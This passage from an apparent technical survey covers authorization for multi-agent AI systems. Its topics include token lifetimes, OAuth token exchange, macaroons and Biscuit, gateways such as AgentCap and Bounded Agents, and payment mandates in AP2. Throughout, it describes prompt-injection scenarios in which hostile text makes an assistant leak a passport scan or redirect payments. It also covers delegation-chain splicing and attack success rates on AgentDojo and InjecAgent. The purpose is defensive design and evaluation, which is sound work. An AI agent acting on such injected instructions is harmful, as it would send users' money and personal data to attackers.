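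In a much smaller study, *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 servers from two public directories and reached 76. Of the 56 on the hosting platform Smithery, 53 required authentication, compared with 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. Smithery's gateway handles OAuth for the servers behind it, which probably explains most of the difference, although careful developers may also be more likely to choose such a platform. Sohail notes that requiring authentication also prevents outsiders from scanning a server's tool descriptions for hidden instructions unless they first get credentials.

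Developers may avoid OAuth because it takes more work than an API key. *Rules Are Not Suggestions*, a presentation from Arcade, which sells tools for connecting agents, lists six stages for an OAuth connection, compared with copying, saving and sending an API key. A platform that handles OAuth for every server may therefore improve security more than another rule that each developer has to implement.

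The limits on a token's audience and lifetime matter most if it leaks, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Sohail tested whether servers check the audience, and neither measured how long tokens last.

### NIST's position on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes technical guidance that many companies follow. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) consists mostly of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how companies should issue, update and revoke the agent's keys.

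By August, NIST staff members Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo had written in NIST's *Back to the Future* that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. People shouldn't give agents their passwords, because a service then can't tell the agent's actions from the person's. A short-lived agent should have credentials that expire just as quickly.

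Fisher and Galluzzo consider the basic tools ready, including SPIFFE, OAuth and tokens limited to one audience. They say DPoP can prevent many kinds of token theft, and point to NIST's draft guidance on managing tokens, NISTIR 8587. They are less confident about consumers' agents, since a bank can't control how an assistant on a customer's laptop stores its keys. Companies aren't required to follow the advice in their post.

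MCP's maintainers have a similar aim. *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026) quotes their August plan for servers to recognise agents through existing identity standards instead of "pasted API keys and long-lived tokens".

### Which measures protect against which leaks

The table below rates each measure as if it were used alone and implemented correctly. "Yes" means the measure prevents misuse of the credential, and "partly" means it limits where, when or how someone can misuse it. The table leaves out Client ID Metadata Documents because they affect who can obtain a token, not what a thief can do with a stolen one.

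| Leak | Five-minute lifetime | Audience restriction | DPoP or mutual TLS | SPIFFE certificate instead of a stored key | Credential proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential published in an agent card | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Credential found in an old log or conversation | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Credential stolen and used within seconds | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
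| Recipient tries the credential at another service | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Callback credential sent to the wrong server | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model tricked into revealing a credential | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker controls the agent | No | No | No | No | Partly |

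## Authority that narrows at every handoff

A token limited to one agent, one service and five minutes could still let the summarising agent edit the user's travel documents. To prevent this, each handover has to drop the permissions the next agent doesn't need, and later agents must not be able to restore them.

### The subset rule

Number the agents in a chain 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let Pᵢ be the set of actions that agent i may take. At every handover, the next agent's permissions must be a subset of the current agent's:

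Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ

This narrowing is called attenuation. Like the summarising agent, the next agent should get only the permissions its subtask needs. If the current agent has permissions Pᵢ and the next agent's subtask needs Nᵢ₊₁, the next agent gets Pᵢ₊₁ = Pᵢ ∩ Nᵢ₊₁.

Suppose the user lets her assistant arrange the Oslo trip and spend up to €400:

| Agent | Actions it asks for | Actions it gets | Spending limit |
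|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistant | {search flights, buy ticket, reserve room, read calendar} | {search flights, buy ticket, reserve room, read calendar} | €400 |
| 2. Booking agent | {search flights, buy ticket, reserve room} | {search flights, buy ticket, reserve room} | €300 |
| 3. Hotel agent | {reserve room, read calendar} | {reserve room} | €60 |

The hotel agent can't read the calendar, even though the assistant can, because the booking agent between them has no calendar permission to pass on. In symbols, P₃ = P₁ ∩ N₂ ∩ N₃. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) likewise defines an agent's authority as the intersection of all the permission sets along its chain. An attacker who takes over the hotel agent can only reserve rooms for up to €60, whatever else the assistant is allowed to do.

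Spending limits and expiry times follow the same rule, so they can only stay the same or fall at each handoff. However, the rule applies to each path through the chain separately. The booking agent could give five hotel agents a limit of €300 each. Every handoff would obey the rule, but together the five could spend €1,500. To prevent that, some system has to keep a running total of their spending.

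The rule also assumes that everyone uses the same names for actions. The travel company may have a permission called "create bookings" and the hotel may have one called "reserve-room". A computer can't tell whether the second is part of the first unless somebody has written down how the two relate.

### What OAuth token exchange records and enforces

OAuth has a standard for swapping one token for another, RFC 8693, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define. It lets an authorization server narrow permissions between two agents. In the Oslo booking, it could work like this:

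1. The assistant calls the booking agent and presents a token that represents the user.
2. The booking agent sends this token to the authorization server as the "subject token", which shows on whose behalf it is asking. It can add an "actor token" that identifies the booking agent itself.
3. It can also name the service it wants to call, here the hotel agent, and the scope it wants.
4. The server checks the tokens and applies its own policy.
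5. If the policy allows the request, the server issues a new token for the hotel agent. In the standard's own example, the new token is valid for one minute.
6. The booking agent presents the new token to the hotel agent.

The new token could contain these fields, among others:

```
{
  "aud": "hotel-agent",
  "sub": "user",
  "scope": "reserve-room",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": {
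      "sub": "assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" is the user. The outer "act" entry names the agent now acting for her, and the entry nested inside it names the previous agent. Each additional agent adds a level of nesting, and the earliest agent is always the innermost.

Two recent papers disagree about this standard. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, writes that token exchange produces a new token with no record of the original chain. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, writes that nested "act" entries do record the chain but don't narrow anyone's permissions. The text of the standard supports Muruaga, but it makes the record optional, so Prakash's description fits any server that leaves it out:

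| Feature | Status in RFC 8693 |
|---|---|
| Checking the tokens in the request | Required |
| Telling the client if the new scope differs from the requested one | Required |
| Actor token in the request | Optional |
| Naming the acting agent in the new token | The server decides |
| List of earlier agents | Optional, and services must ignore it when they decide on access |
| Statement of who may act for the user ("may_act") | Optional |
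| New scope no wider than the old one | No rule |

The last row matters most here. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting abuse with scopes and short token lifetimes, but a server still complies with the standard if it issues a new token with the same scope as the old one, or a wider scope. They also leave the meaning of each scope to the service that defines it, so a general rule requiring the new scope to be a subset of the old one would have been hard to write.

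After exchanging the user's token for a narrower one, the booking agent still holds the original. If the user revokes the original, the narrower token may keep working until it expires, because the standard leaves it to each implementation whether to pass on revocations. An agent can also get more access than it needs by asking for several scopes and services in one request. If it asks for two scopes at three services, it is asking for both scopes at all three.

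The list of earlier agents is only as reliable as the server that wrote it, because the server signs the token but the agents don't sign their own entries. According to *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an individual submission to the OAuth working group from February 2026, a compromised agent could therefore present a user's token from one job with another agent's credential from a different job. The server would find both valid and sign a record of a handover that never happened. A server can make this harder by using "may_act" to name the permitted next agent in advance, but agents often choose their partners after work begins.

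Several draft standards try to make the record dependable. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the current standard permits nested entries but has no common rules for preserving or checking them. They propose six sets of rules, including ones that disclose the whole chain, part of it or only the current agent. *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), a related draft, lists MCP and A2A among the systems that need this. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that OAuth also lacks a consistent way to represent such agents across token types. If these drafts become standards, the hotel agent could learn more reliably who had handled the booking.

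### Restrictions that later holders cannot remove

With token exchange, the booking agent has to contact an authorization server at every handover. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, let the holder add a restriction without contacting a server. They use a keyed hash, H(key, text), which turns a secret key and some text into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work out the key from the code.

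Suppose the bank issues a macaroon to the assistant. The bank has a secret key K and gives the token an identifier, id. Three codes follow, each made with the previous one as its key:

- The bank computes s₀ = H(K, id) and gives s₀ to the assistant.
- The assistant computes s₁ = H(s₀, "hotel deposits only") and gives s₁ to the booking agent.
- The booking agent computes s₂ = H(s₁, "at most €60") and gives s₂ to the hotel agent.

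The identifier and the list of restrictions travel with the code. When the hotel agent asks for a deposit, the bank starts from K, repeats the calculation with the listed restrictions and checks that it gets s₂. If the hotel agent deletes "at most €60" from the list, the bank's calculation gives s₁. The hotel agent doesn't have s₁ and can't derive it from s₂, so the bank refuses the request. The hotel agent can still add restrictions, because it can use s₂ as the key for the next code.

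The protection works only against later holders. The assistant still has s₀, so anyone who steals its copy gets a token without either restriction.

Macaroons also have a weakness when several companies need to check them. As Prakash explains, whoever checks a macaroon needs the secret key K, and anyone with K can create new tokens. This is no problem if only the bank checks its tokens. But if the travel company and the hotel also had to check them, either could forge the user's permission to spend money.

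Biscuit, a later design, avoids the shared secret by using pairs of private and public keys. The issuer signs the first block of permissions, B₀, together with a new public key p₁. It gives the assistant the token and the matching private key k₁. The assistant uses k₁ to sign its own restrictions, B₁, together with another new public key p₂:

σ₀ = Sign(k₀, B₀ ‖ p₁)

σ₁ = Sign(k₁, B₁ ‖ p₂)

Here k₀ is the issuer's private key, and ‖ denotes concatenation. The assistant passes the booking agent the blocks, the signatures and k₂, but keeps k₁. To check the token, a service needs only the issuer's public key. It verifies the first signature, finds p₁ in what the issuer signed, uses p₁ to verify the second signature, and continues to the end of the chain. The presenter must also have the private key that matches the last public key in the chain. If the booking agent removed B₁, the chain would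 end at p₁, and the agent would need k₁, which it doesn't have.

Biscuit's restrictions can be more detailed because agents write them in Datalog, a simple logic language. For example, a block can limit the holder to using only the search tool, and only before noon.

Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine identity standards by reading their specifications. They rate macaroons and Biscuit as fully supporting narrowing, and token exchange as partly supporting it. None of the three requires an agent to narrow anything, so a careless booking agent can still pass on a token unchanged. A thief may also be able to use a copied macaroon or Biscuit unless a restriction ties it to a key that the proper holder keeps.

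### A signed chain for A2A and MCP

AIP, the Agent Identity Protocol, builds on Biscuit and specifies how to carry its tokens, which Prakash calls invocation-bound capability tokens, in A2A and MCP. For one handover, AIP uses an ordinary signed token. For longer chains it uses a Biscuit, and each agent that passes on work adds a block that names the receiver, lists narrower permissions and gives a reason for the handover. When the work is finished, the last agent can add a block with the result and the cost.

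In Prakash's three-agent example, the first agent may use any tool and has a $5.00 budget. It gives a research agent permission to search and browse, with a $0.50 budget. The research agent gives a temporary agent permission only to search, with a $0.10 budget. The temporary agent reports a cost of $0.03, and AIP signs that report but doesn't check whether it's accurate.

An A2A agent would advertise its AIP identity in its agent card, and its clients would send the token in the task's metadata. In MCP, the token goes in a request header instead. An A2A server may store or log the metadata with the rest of the task, which brings back part of the problem with tokens in messages. Prakash recommends token lifetimes under an hour and acknowledges that the token alone doesn't stop a thief from replaying it before it expires.

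AIP also doesn't keep a running balance against each token's spending limit, so other software has to track the total. If the hotel agent's token has a limit of €60, AIP alone won't stop the agent from charging €60 twice.

Prakash ran 600 scripted attacks, 100 in each of six categories. AIP rejected them all, while an ordinary signed token stopped every attack in four categories and none in the other two. In one of those two, an agent passed on work after reaching the maximum number of handovers. In the other, it left the reason for the handover blank. An ordinary token couldn't have stopped either, because it has no handover limit and no field for a reason. Leaving the reason blank is also hardly an attack, since a dishonest agent can write anything there.

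AIP's checks were quick in tests. AIP added 0.22 milliseconds to an MCP call on a single machine. In ten runs of a two-agent job with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, it added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.75 seconds. Each handoff adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. Prakash hasn't yet tested the A2A version between separate organisations, where a signed chain would be most useful.

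*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also proposes signing an agent's limits into its credential. It argues that if the limits exist only in a policy that software checks later, one wrong setting can silently widen them. In its design, developers, operators and later parties each sign a narrower set of permissions before the agent starts work. The paper describes an architecture and contains no measurements. It also notes that A2A has no standard format for delegation chains, so two companies would first have to agree on a design such as AIP or InterSAGE.

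### Checking each action at a gateway

A signed token can be passed between companies, but it doesn't record what an agent does with it. A gateway, a program between an agent and its tools, can check each action when the agent attempts it.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a gateway for MCP tools. When the model proposes a tool call, AgentCap decides whether to issue a signed token for that one action. In their banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds, covers one transfer and requires the agent to have checked the balance first. An agent can give its token to another agent in the same session under these conditions, where the dashes mark the new holder's token:

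a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

At each handoff, the action a and the resource r stay the same. The number of permitted calls b and the expiry time e can't increase, and the number of further handoffs d must fall, so every chain ends. This is a very strict form of the subset rule. Each token starts with a single action, so there are no spare permissions to remove.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public benchmarks that plant hostile instructions in what an agent reads. AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks. They also ran ordinary tasks to see how much useful work AgentCap would block:

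| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Drop in completed ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

The defence greatly reduced successful attacks, but its effect on ordinary tasks is hard to estimate from these numbers. AgentDojo had only 97 ordinary tasks and InjecAgent had 51, so the drops in performance amount to between one and seven tasks, and each condition ran only once. The researchers wrote the policies themselves, though they fixed them before the tests. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence.

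These benchmarks test whether a gateway can control an agent's tool calls, so they also provide little evidence about handovers. The direct evidence on delegation comes from scripted scenarios in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run agents to future work, so they haven't tested the situation A2A was made for.

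In Dantuluri and Sundi's design, an agent asks an authorization broker for a new token with fewer permissions at each handover, and the broker also checks every tool call. To measure the effect, they generated 2,000 random scenarios in an invented environment with 8,100 possible actions and assumed that an attacker had taken over one sub-agent. That sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with all 8,100 when each agent passed on the same broad token.

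The ratio is 5,400 to 1, but it follows almost entirely from the design. If the tokens in a test permit 1.5 actions on average and the broker enforces them, the attacker can perform 1.5 actions on average. A larger invented environment would have produced a larger ratio. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and put more weight on the general result that the damage depends on the size of the subtask, not the size of the company. That is a good reason to narrow permissions, but the test doesn't show how often a real company could describe a subtask in one or two actions.

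The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, which mainly confirms that it checks signatures and handles damaged tokens safely. Even if its signatures were only 64 bits long, which is short by current standards, 200,000 random guesses would have about a one in 92 trillion chance of producing a valid one. The researchers also ran a more useful test of 11 attacks on the design itself, such as removing a restriction or using a token whose parent they had revoked, and all 11 failed.

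On a laptop with no network delay, a decision takes about 2.6 microseconds and a token exchange about 5.4. The researchers designed the scenarios themselves, and their employer sells a product based on the same principles. They haven't yet tested the broker with a live model or connected it to any of the frameworks they criticise.

### Permitted actions that cause harm together

The subset rule applies to each action separately. Suppose the user wants her assistant to read her travel documents and email her itinerary to a friend. The assistant needs permission to read documents and send email. Hidden text in a hotel's confirmation could make it email her passport scan to a stranger. Both actions are permitted, and removing either permission would also prevent the assistant from doing what she asked.

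Splitting the work between agents doesn't solve this. The assistant could let one agent only read documents and another only send email. Both would have fewer permissions than the assistant, as the rule requires. But the first agent could still put the passport scan in a message to the second, which could then email it, because narrowing permissions doesn't restrict what agents tell one another.

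Muruaga's answer is to ban certain combinations. In Bounded Agents, a gateway keeps a record of the types of action that agents have taken during a session. If the policy bans reading confidential files and then sending external email, the gateway permits the first and refuses the second. At each handover, the permitted actions can only shrink and the list of bans can only grow:

- Permitted actions: A₃ = A₁ ∩ A₂
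- Banned combinations: X₃ = X₁ ∪ X₂

A₁ and X₁ belong to the agent handing over the work, A₂ and X₂ belong to the receiving agent's role, and A₃ and X₃ are what the receiving agent ends up with. Because the record covers the whole session, the gateway can also catch a combination in which one agent reads the file and another sends the email.

To test the gateway without depending on how well a model resists manipulation, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. In 609 such AgentDojo cases, the gateway blocked every attack that sent out data or money. Without protection, these attacks had succeeded 75–100% of the time, depending on the domain. The gateway also blocked all 544 data-theft cases in InjecAgent and made the expected decision in all 99 of a separate set of scripted chains with two to eight handovers. On an otherwise idle laptop,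 99% of its checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds.

These results depend heavily on the list of bans. When Muruaga removed one banned pair from the list for InjecAgent, 39.9% of the data-theft attacks succeeded. Eight types of action form 28 possible pairs, which a careful person can review. But some attacks need three steps. Without using a banned pair, an agent could read a confidential file, copy its contents into a new document and then share that document internally. Eight types of action form 336 ordered sequences of three different steps, and someone has to decide which are dangerous. Muruaga used between three and nine banned pairs and up to eight longer sequences per test environment.

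An attacker can also divide the work between sessions. If the assistant reads the passport scan on Monday and sends the email in a new session on Tuesday, the gateway permits both, a limitation Muruaga acknowledges. The same problem occurs when two companies each run their own gateway. The travel company's gateway may record that its agent read a document, but the hotel's gateway can't access that record unless the companies share their records, which may be confidential. Surapani and colleagues count limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

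The bans also prevent useful work. Across 949 AgentDojo cases with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the complete set of Muruaga's checks reduced the share of user tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points. The loss fell to 8.6 points when the test simulated a person who approved some of the blocked actions. This smaller loss depends on more approval requests, which bring back the risk of consent fatigue. Even with simulated approvals, the completion rate fell by 13 points for Slack tasks, though it barely fell for travel tasks.

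Bounded Agents may not have needed its bans on combinations to stop every attack in AgentDojo. Muruaga also compared it with Progent, a system that applies rules to each tool call. With hand-written rules, Progent also stopped every attack in the domains both systems could run, and users' tasks succeeded about equally often. Carefully written rules for single calls may therefore be enough for many of these test cases. The argument for tracking combinations is still sound, but this benchmark doesn't show how much the tracking adds.

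AgentCap also bans combinations of permissions. Another drawback of such bans is that they can conflict with other rules. In an example policy for customer service, AgentCap's policy checker found that one rule required an agent to hold a certain permission before it could delete a customer's record, while another prohibited it from holding that permission together with the permission to delete. No agent could have deleted a record. The checker caught the mistake before anyone used the policy, but such conflicts will become more likely as companies add more bans.

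### Misuse of a permission the agent needs

Some attacks need only one permitted action, so a list of banned combinations of actions doesn't help against them. If the user asks her assistant to pay the hotel, the assistant must be able to make a payment, and an attacker can use hostile text to try to change the recipient. In Muruaga's InjecAgent test, 60.4% of the attacks that aimed to cause direct harm still succeeded with the full list in place.

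AgentCap deals with this by checking where important details came from. The policy marks the payment's recipient as sensitive and classifies each source of information as trusted or untrusted. The user's request is trusted, while an email or a web page usually isn't. AgentCap refuses the payment if the recipient's account number appears only in an untrusted source, but the payment can go ahead if the user gave the number herself.

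This protects against a swapped account number, but it can also block ordinary requests. Suppose the user says, "Pay the invoice the hotel sent me." The account number may appear only in the hotel's email, so AgentCap would refuse unless the policy treats that field as trusted. If the policy does, a forged invoice could get through. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o exploited places where the policy hadn't marked a detail as sensitive or hadn't labeled the field it came from.

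Bounded Agents instead compares each action with a task description that somebody writes before the session starts. If the user asked for a hotel, the gateway blocks an attempt to delete files because it is outside the task. In the AgentDojo cases, this reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that changed records from 90.5% to 12.1%.

Of the 18 attacks that still got through, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task, and 12 of those created calendar events. If the user asks the assistant to add her flight to her calendar, the gateway has to let the assistant create events, and it can't tell a false event from a real one by the type of action alone. A more detailed description could specify the title and date of the permitted event, but somebody would have to write it before the assistant had found the flight.

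## Approvals tied to one task, and sensitive data kept away from agents

If the user sees a calendar event's title and date before the assistant creates it, she can catch a false event that a gateway can't detect. Several designs therefore have her approve an exact action and give the service a way to check her approval. Others make sensitive data bypass the agents, so the agents can't leak it.

### The vacation booking, repaired

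Louck and colleagues make seven proposals for A2A:

1. Tokens for payments and identity documents should expire after a single use or a fixed time, between 30 seconds and five minutes.
2. The user should confirm each sensitive transaction with a text-message code, a biometric check or a bank login.
3. Scopes should describe exact permissions, such as one payment of $1,000 to a particular hotel on a particular date.
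4. Messages or tasks should have a consent field.
5. Sensitive data should go directly from the user to the service that needs it.
6. One approval should be able to cover a related series of payments.
7. The protocol should support payment rules such as PSD2, the European Union's payment services directive.

They also add a task state, USER_CONSENT_REQUIRED. An agent that is about to spend money or share personal data moves the task into this state and stops until the user agrees. The assistant's interface can recognise the state and show a dedicated consent prompt instead of an ordinary chat message. Only the user can answer this request, whereas another agent or service may answer A2A's authorization-required state, which also pauses a task.

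Louck and colleagues expect this to provide verifiable evidence of her approval. But the state, like a consent field, is only a label that an agent sets, so a compromised agent could resume the task without asking her.

Their repaired version of the vacation booking has ten steps:

1. The user asks her assistant to book a flight, a hotel and a taxi.
2. The assistant asks to share only the dates when she is free, and she agrees. Her medical appointments stay private.
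3. The assistant asks her to approve $1,000 for the hotel, $500 for the flight and $50 for the taxi. She can catch a wrong price before any money moves.
4. The assistant asks her bank for a five-minute token for this vacation. The narrow scope prevents unrelated payments.
5. The bank issues the token.
6. The assistant gives the token to the booking agent.
7. The booking agent asks the bank to make the payments.
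8. The bank asks the user to confirm with a text-message code or a biometric check. A thief who has only the token can't complete a payment.
9. She confirms, and the bank pays.
10. The token expires, so nobody can use it for another charge next week.

Most of the protection comes from step 8, when the bank itself prompts the user. The assistant writes the prompts in steps 2 and 3, so a compromised assistant could show the user $500 and ask the bank for $5,000. When the bank issues the token, its only evidence that she approved anything is the assistant's claim. The bank's prompt is the first one that no agent controls, but it helps only if it shows the amounts and the payees. If it read "Confirm your vacation payment", she could approve the $5,000 without knowing it.

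The booking agent still holds the token for up to five minutes. In the example, the token's scope is payment for "vacation X on Date Y", which names no payees or amounts. The third proposal would include both. Without them, a compromised booking agent could send $1,000 to another company, and the bank would depend on the user to notice. An exact scope would let the bank refuse that payment, but the agent could still book a worse room at the same hotel for the same price. It might also pay the hotel twice, because a token for three payments can't expire after its first use. To prevent that, the bank has to mark each of the three payments as used when it is made.

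Louck and colleagues list direct transfer as a benefit of the repaired booking, but the token goes through both agents. If the bank itself paid the hotel, the airline and the taxi company after step 9, neither agent would need a token.

### Permissions that a service can read

A bank can enforce an exact payment only if it receives the details in a form that software can check. OAuth has a standard for this, Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396). Instead of a short scope such as "make payments", the client sends a structured description of what it wants to do. For the hotel deposit in Oslo, the description might look like this:

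```
{
  "type": "hotel_deposit",
  "actions": ["pay"],
  "payee": "Harbour Hotel",
  "amount": "60.00",
  "currency": "EUR"
}
```

The bank can show these details on its consent screen, copy them into the token and refuse a charge of €100. The standard provides the general structure, but each service has to define its own request types. "hotel_deposit" is an invented type, and a bank that doesn't recognise it can't process the request.

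AGNTCY uses the same structure in its sample of a task-bound token, the one that lets an agent restart a payment service for Alex:

| Part of the token | What it contains |
|---|---|
| User | Alex |
| Agents | The agent now acting for Alex, and another in the chain |
| Task | The identifiers of the A2A task and conversation |
| Permission | Restart one named service through one server |
| Key | A fingerprint of the key that the token's holder must have |
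| Expiry | A fixed time |

The server could check the action and the service, and refuse a thief who lacked the key. The task identifier is harder to use. AGNTCY intends the permission to end with the task, but a server that checks only the token would accept it until it expired, even after the task ended.

AGNTCY's identity service already implements parts of this design. It issues agents verifiable identities, and its task-based access control lets administrators decide which tools an agent may use. The rules refer to tools by their real names, such as "gmail_find_email". The service checks the rules at each call, so a ban on a tool can apply to the agent's next call without waiting for a token to expire.

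Despite its name, task-based access control gives an agent standing permission. An agent that may search email can do so for every task until somebody changes the rule. To tie permission to a single task, AGNTCY still needs three pieces:

- an A2A extension in which the client names the operation it wants;
- a connection between the service's approval prompts and A2A's authorization-required state;
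- an agreed format for the task-bound token, with rules for checking it and for whether an agent may use it more than once during a task.

The first of these needs a strict rule, because the client writes the declaration and may be dishonest. The declaration can narrow the client's permissions for a request but must not expand them. Suppose the travel company lets the assistant view and create bookings. If the assistant declares that it only wants to view them, the booking agent can refuse an attempt to buy a ticket, even if hostile text caused the attempt. If the assistant declares that it wants to issue refunds, it should still be unable to do so, since the travel company never gave it that permission.

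The booking agent must also check the requested work itself, because a client could declare a search and then write "buy the cheapest one" in its message. Under AGNTCY's approach, the receiving agent compares the declaration with the request in the message and refuses or pauses the task if they differ. A language model will often have to make that comparison, so the booking agent still needs firm limits on its tools.

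### Approval on a separate device

A compromised agent can mislead the user only through prompts that it writes or delivers. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, avoids the agent's prompts by having the authorization server contact her on another device. Parecki (2025), in *Re*, an email to the OAuth mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force, includes an example from Jean-François Lombardo of Amazon Web Services. A patient named Alice phones an AI support agent to renew her insulin prescription:

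1. The agent works out which permissions it needs and sends them to the authorization server, along with Alice's identifier.
2. The server returns a reference number, and the agent begins checking whether she has approved.
3. The server sends a notification to her registered device, showing the client and the permissions it wants.
4. Alice unlocks the device and approves.
5. The agent receives a token and renews the prescription.

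Alice's login details never pass through the agent, and the agent can't change the notification after the server has created it. But the agent still chooses what to request. If the only permission available is "manage prescriptions", the notification will show her those words and won't mention insulin. Lombardo's version therefore uses a Rich Authorization Request to describe the renewal more exactly.

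In the discussion, Dick Hardt wrote that CIBA covers authentication and doesn't address how to obtain consent. Parecki replied that the specification has a section headed "OpenID Provider Obtains End-User Consent/Authorization". The heading shows that consent is part of the process, but whether the person learns enough to decide depends on what the server displays.

Jonathan Rosenberg objected with the example of a truck driver who phones a motel chain's AI agent to book a room. The driver doesn't have the chain's app and can't look at his phone while driving. Call centres handle this today by giving staff accounts that can make reservations for any customer, and companies are now giving AI agents the same broad access. Rosenberg wanted the agent to get a narrower token by collecting personal details such as the driver's date of birth. Lombardo replied that anyone who knows those details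 could impersonate the driver. He suggested that even asking for codes from a secret sheet would be better, though the driver can't safely read a sheet either. The realistic choices for this customer may be to pull over or to accept weaker proof for a booking he can cancel.

Otsuka and colleagues judge that CIBA can't scale to the speed of autonomous agents. This is plausible for an agent that needs hundreds of permissions an hour, since nobody could answer that many notifications. The objection is much weaker for the three payments in a vacation booking.

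The OID4VP extension for A2A also moves the approval to the user's own device, but it asks her to prove something about herself. The proof is a digitally signed credential, such as a driving licence that a government has issued to a phone's wallet app. If the user wanted to rent a car in Oslo, it could work like this:

1. The rental agent's card lists the extension.
2. When the rental agent needs to see a licence, it moves the task into the authorization-required state and attaches a request for one.
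3. The assistant forwards the request to the wallet on the user's phone.
4. She approves, and the wallet creates a signed reply that includes a random value from this request. Nobody can reuse the reply for another request.
5. The rental agent checks the signatures without contacting the government office that issued the licence.

DSR Corporation, which developed the extension, also allows the client agent to control its own wallet. This suits a credential about the agent, such as proof that a travel association has accredited it. If the agent's wallet held the user's licence, the agent could present it without asking her.

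A valid licence shows that the user may drive, and her approval shows that she agreed to share it. Her approval doesn't show that she accepted the rental price unless the request includes the price for her to sign. If the reply travels back through the assistant, the assistant may be able to read her date of birth and licence number unless the wallet encrypts the reply for the rental agent.

DSR Corporation reported two open-source implementations in April 2026. To become official, the experimental extension needs a vote by the A2A Project's steering committee.

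### Direct transfer

The fifth proposal from Louck and colleagues keeps sensitive data away from the agents. When the airline needs the user's passport number, the booking agent sends her to the airline's website to enter it. The agent learns only that the airline has the number. The number never enters a message, a stored conversation or a model's context, so no prompt injection can extract it from the agents. Payments can work the same way if the agent sends her to her bank.

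This is the most complete protection for data that an agent doesn't need to read, which includes most passport numbers and all card numbers. It doesn't work for a calendar, because the assistant has to know which dates are free before it can plan a trip. The user also has to be available. The main new danger is that a hijacked agent could send her to a fake copy of her bank's website that captures her password. Opening the bank's app herself is safer than following the agent's link.

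Agents can also use a credential without receiving it. *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026), a draft standard, describes a broker that does more than the credential proxies covered earlier. The agent sends the broker a reference to a permission. The broker then checks the agent's identity and the company's rules, obtains a credential, performs the operation and returns only the result. Ordinary tokens last four hours and privileged ones 30 minutes. The most powerful last 15 minutes, can't be renewed and require a person's approval. The draft doesn't specify what that person must be shown, so they could approve a request as vague as "make payments".

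### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, combines exact approvals with a trusted screen. It works as an extension to A2A, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is continuing to standardise it. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and they treat every agent as a potential attacker, including the user's own assistant.

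AP2 uses mandates, which are signed statements of what the user has authorized. With the user present, a hotel booking works as follows:

1. The assistant chooses a room, and the hotel signs a checkout document with the details and the price.
2. The assistant prepares a Checkout Mandate for the hotel and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the payment. Both contain a fingerprint of the hotel's document, so neither works for a different purchase.
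3. A "trusted surface" shows both mandates to the user. It might be a screen in her banking app, and it must not use a language model.
4. She approves with a fingerprint, for example, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
5. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds her card details. That company checks the mandate and returns a payment token for this purchase.
6. The assistant passes the token and the Checkout Mandate to the hotel, which confirms that the purchase hasn't changed and collects the money.
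7. The hotel and its payment processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

Like the booking agent in the repaired vacation booking, the assistant handles a payment token, but this token is tied to a single checkout. If the assistant changes the room or the price, the fingerprints no longer match and the hotel must refuse. The card number stays with the payment companies.

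AP2 also lets the company that provides the assistant sign for the user, without her own key, if the hotel and the payment companies trust that company. The hotel and payment companies can then verify only that the assistant's provider vouches for her approval.

AP2's other mode is for purchases while the user is away, such as "book a room in Oslo if the price falls below €120". The user approves an open mandate, which sets limits that can cover the merchants, items, amount, dates and, for repeated payments, the total budget. When the assistant finds a suitable room, it uses its own key to sign a closed mandate for that exact purchase. The hotel and the payment companies check the closed mandate against the limits. The open mandate names the assistant's key, so a thief can't use a stolen copy without that key. AP2 recommends giving open mandates the shortest practical lifetime, and those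 in its examples last an hour.

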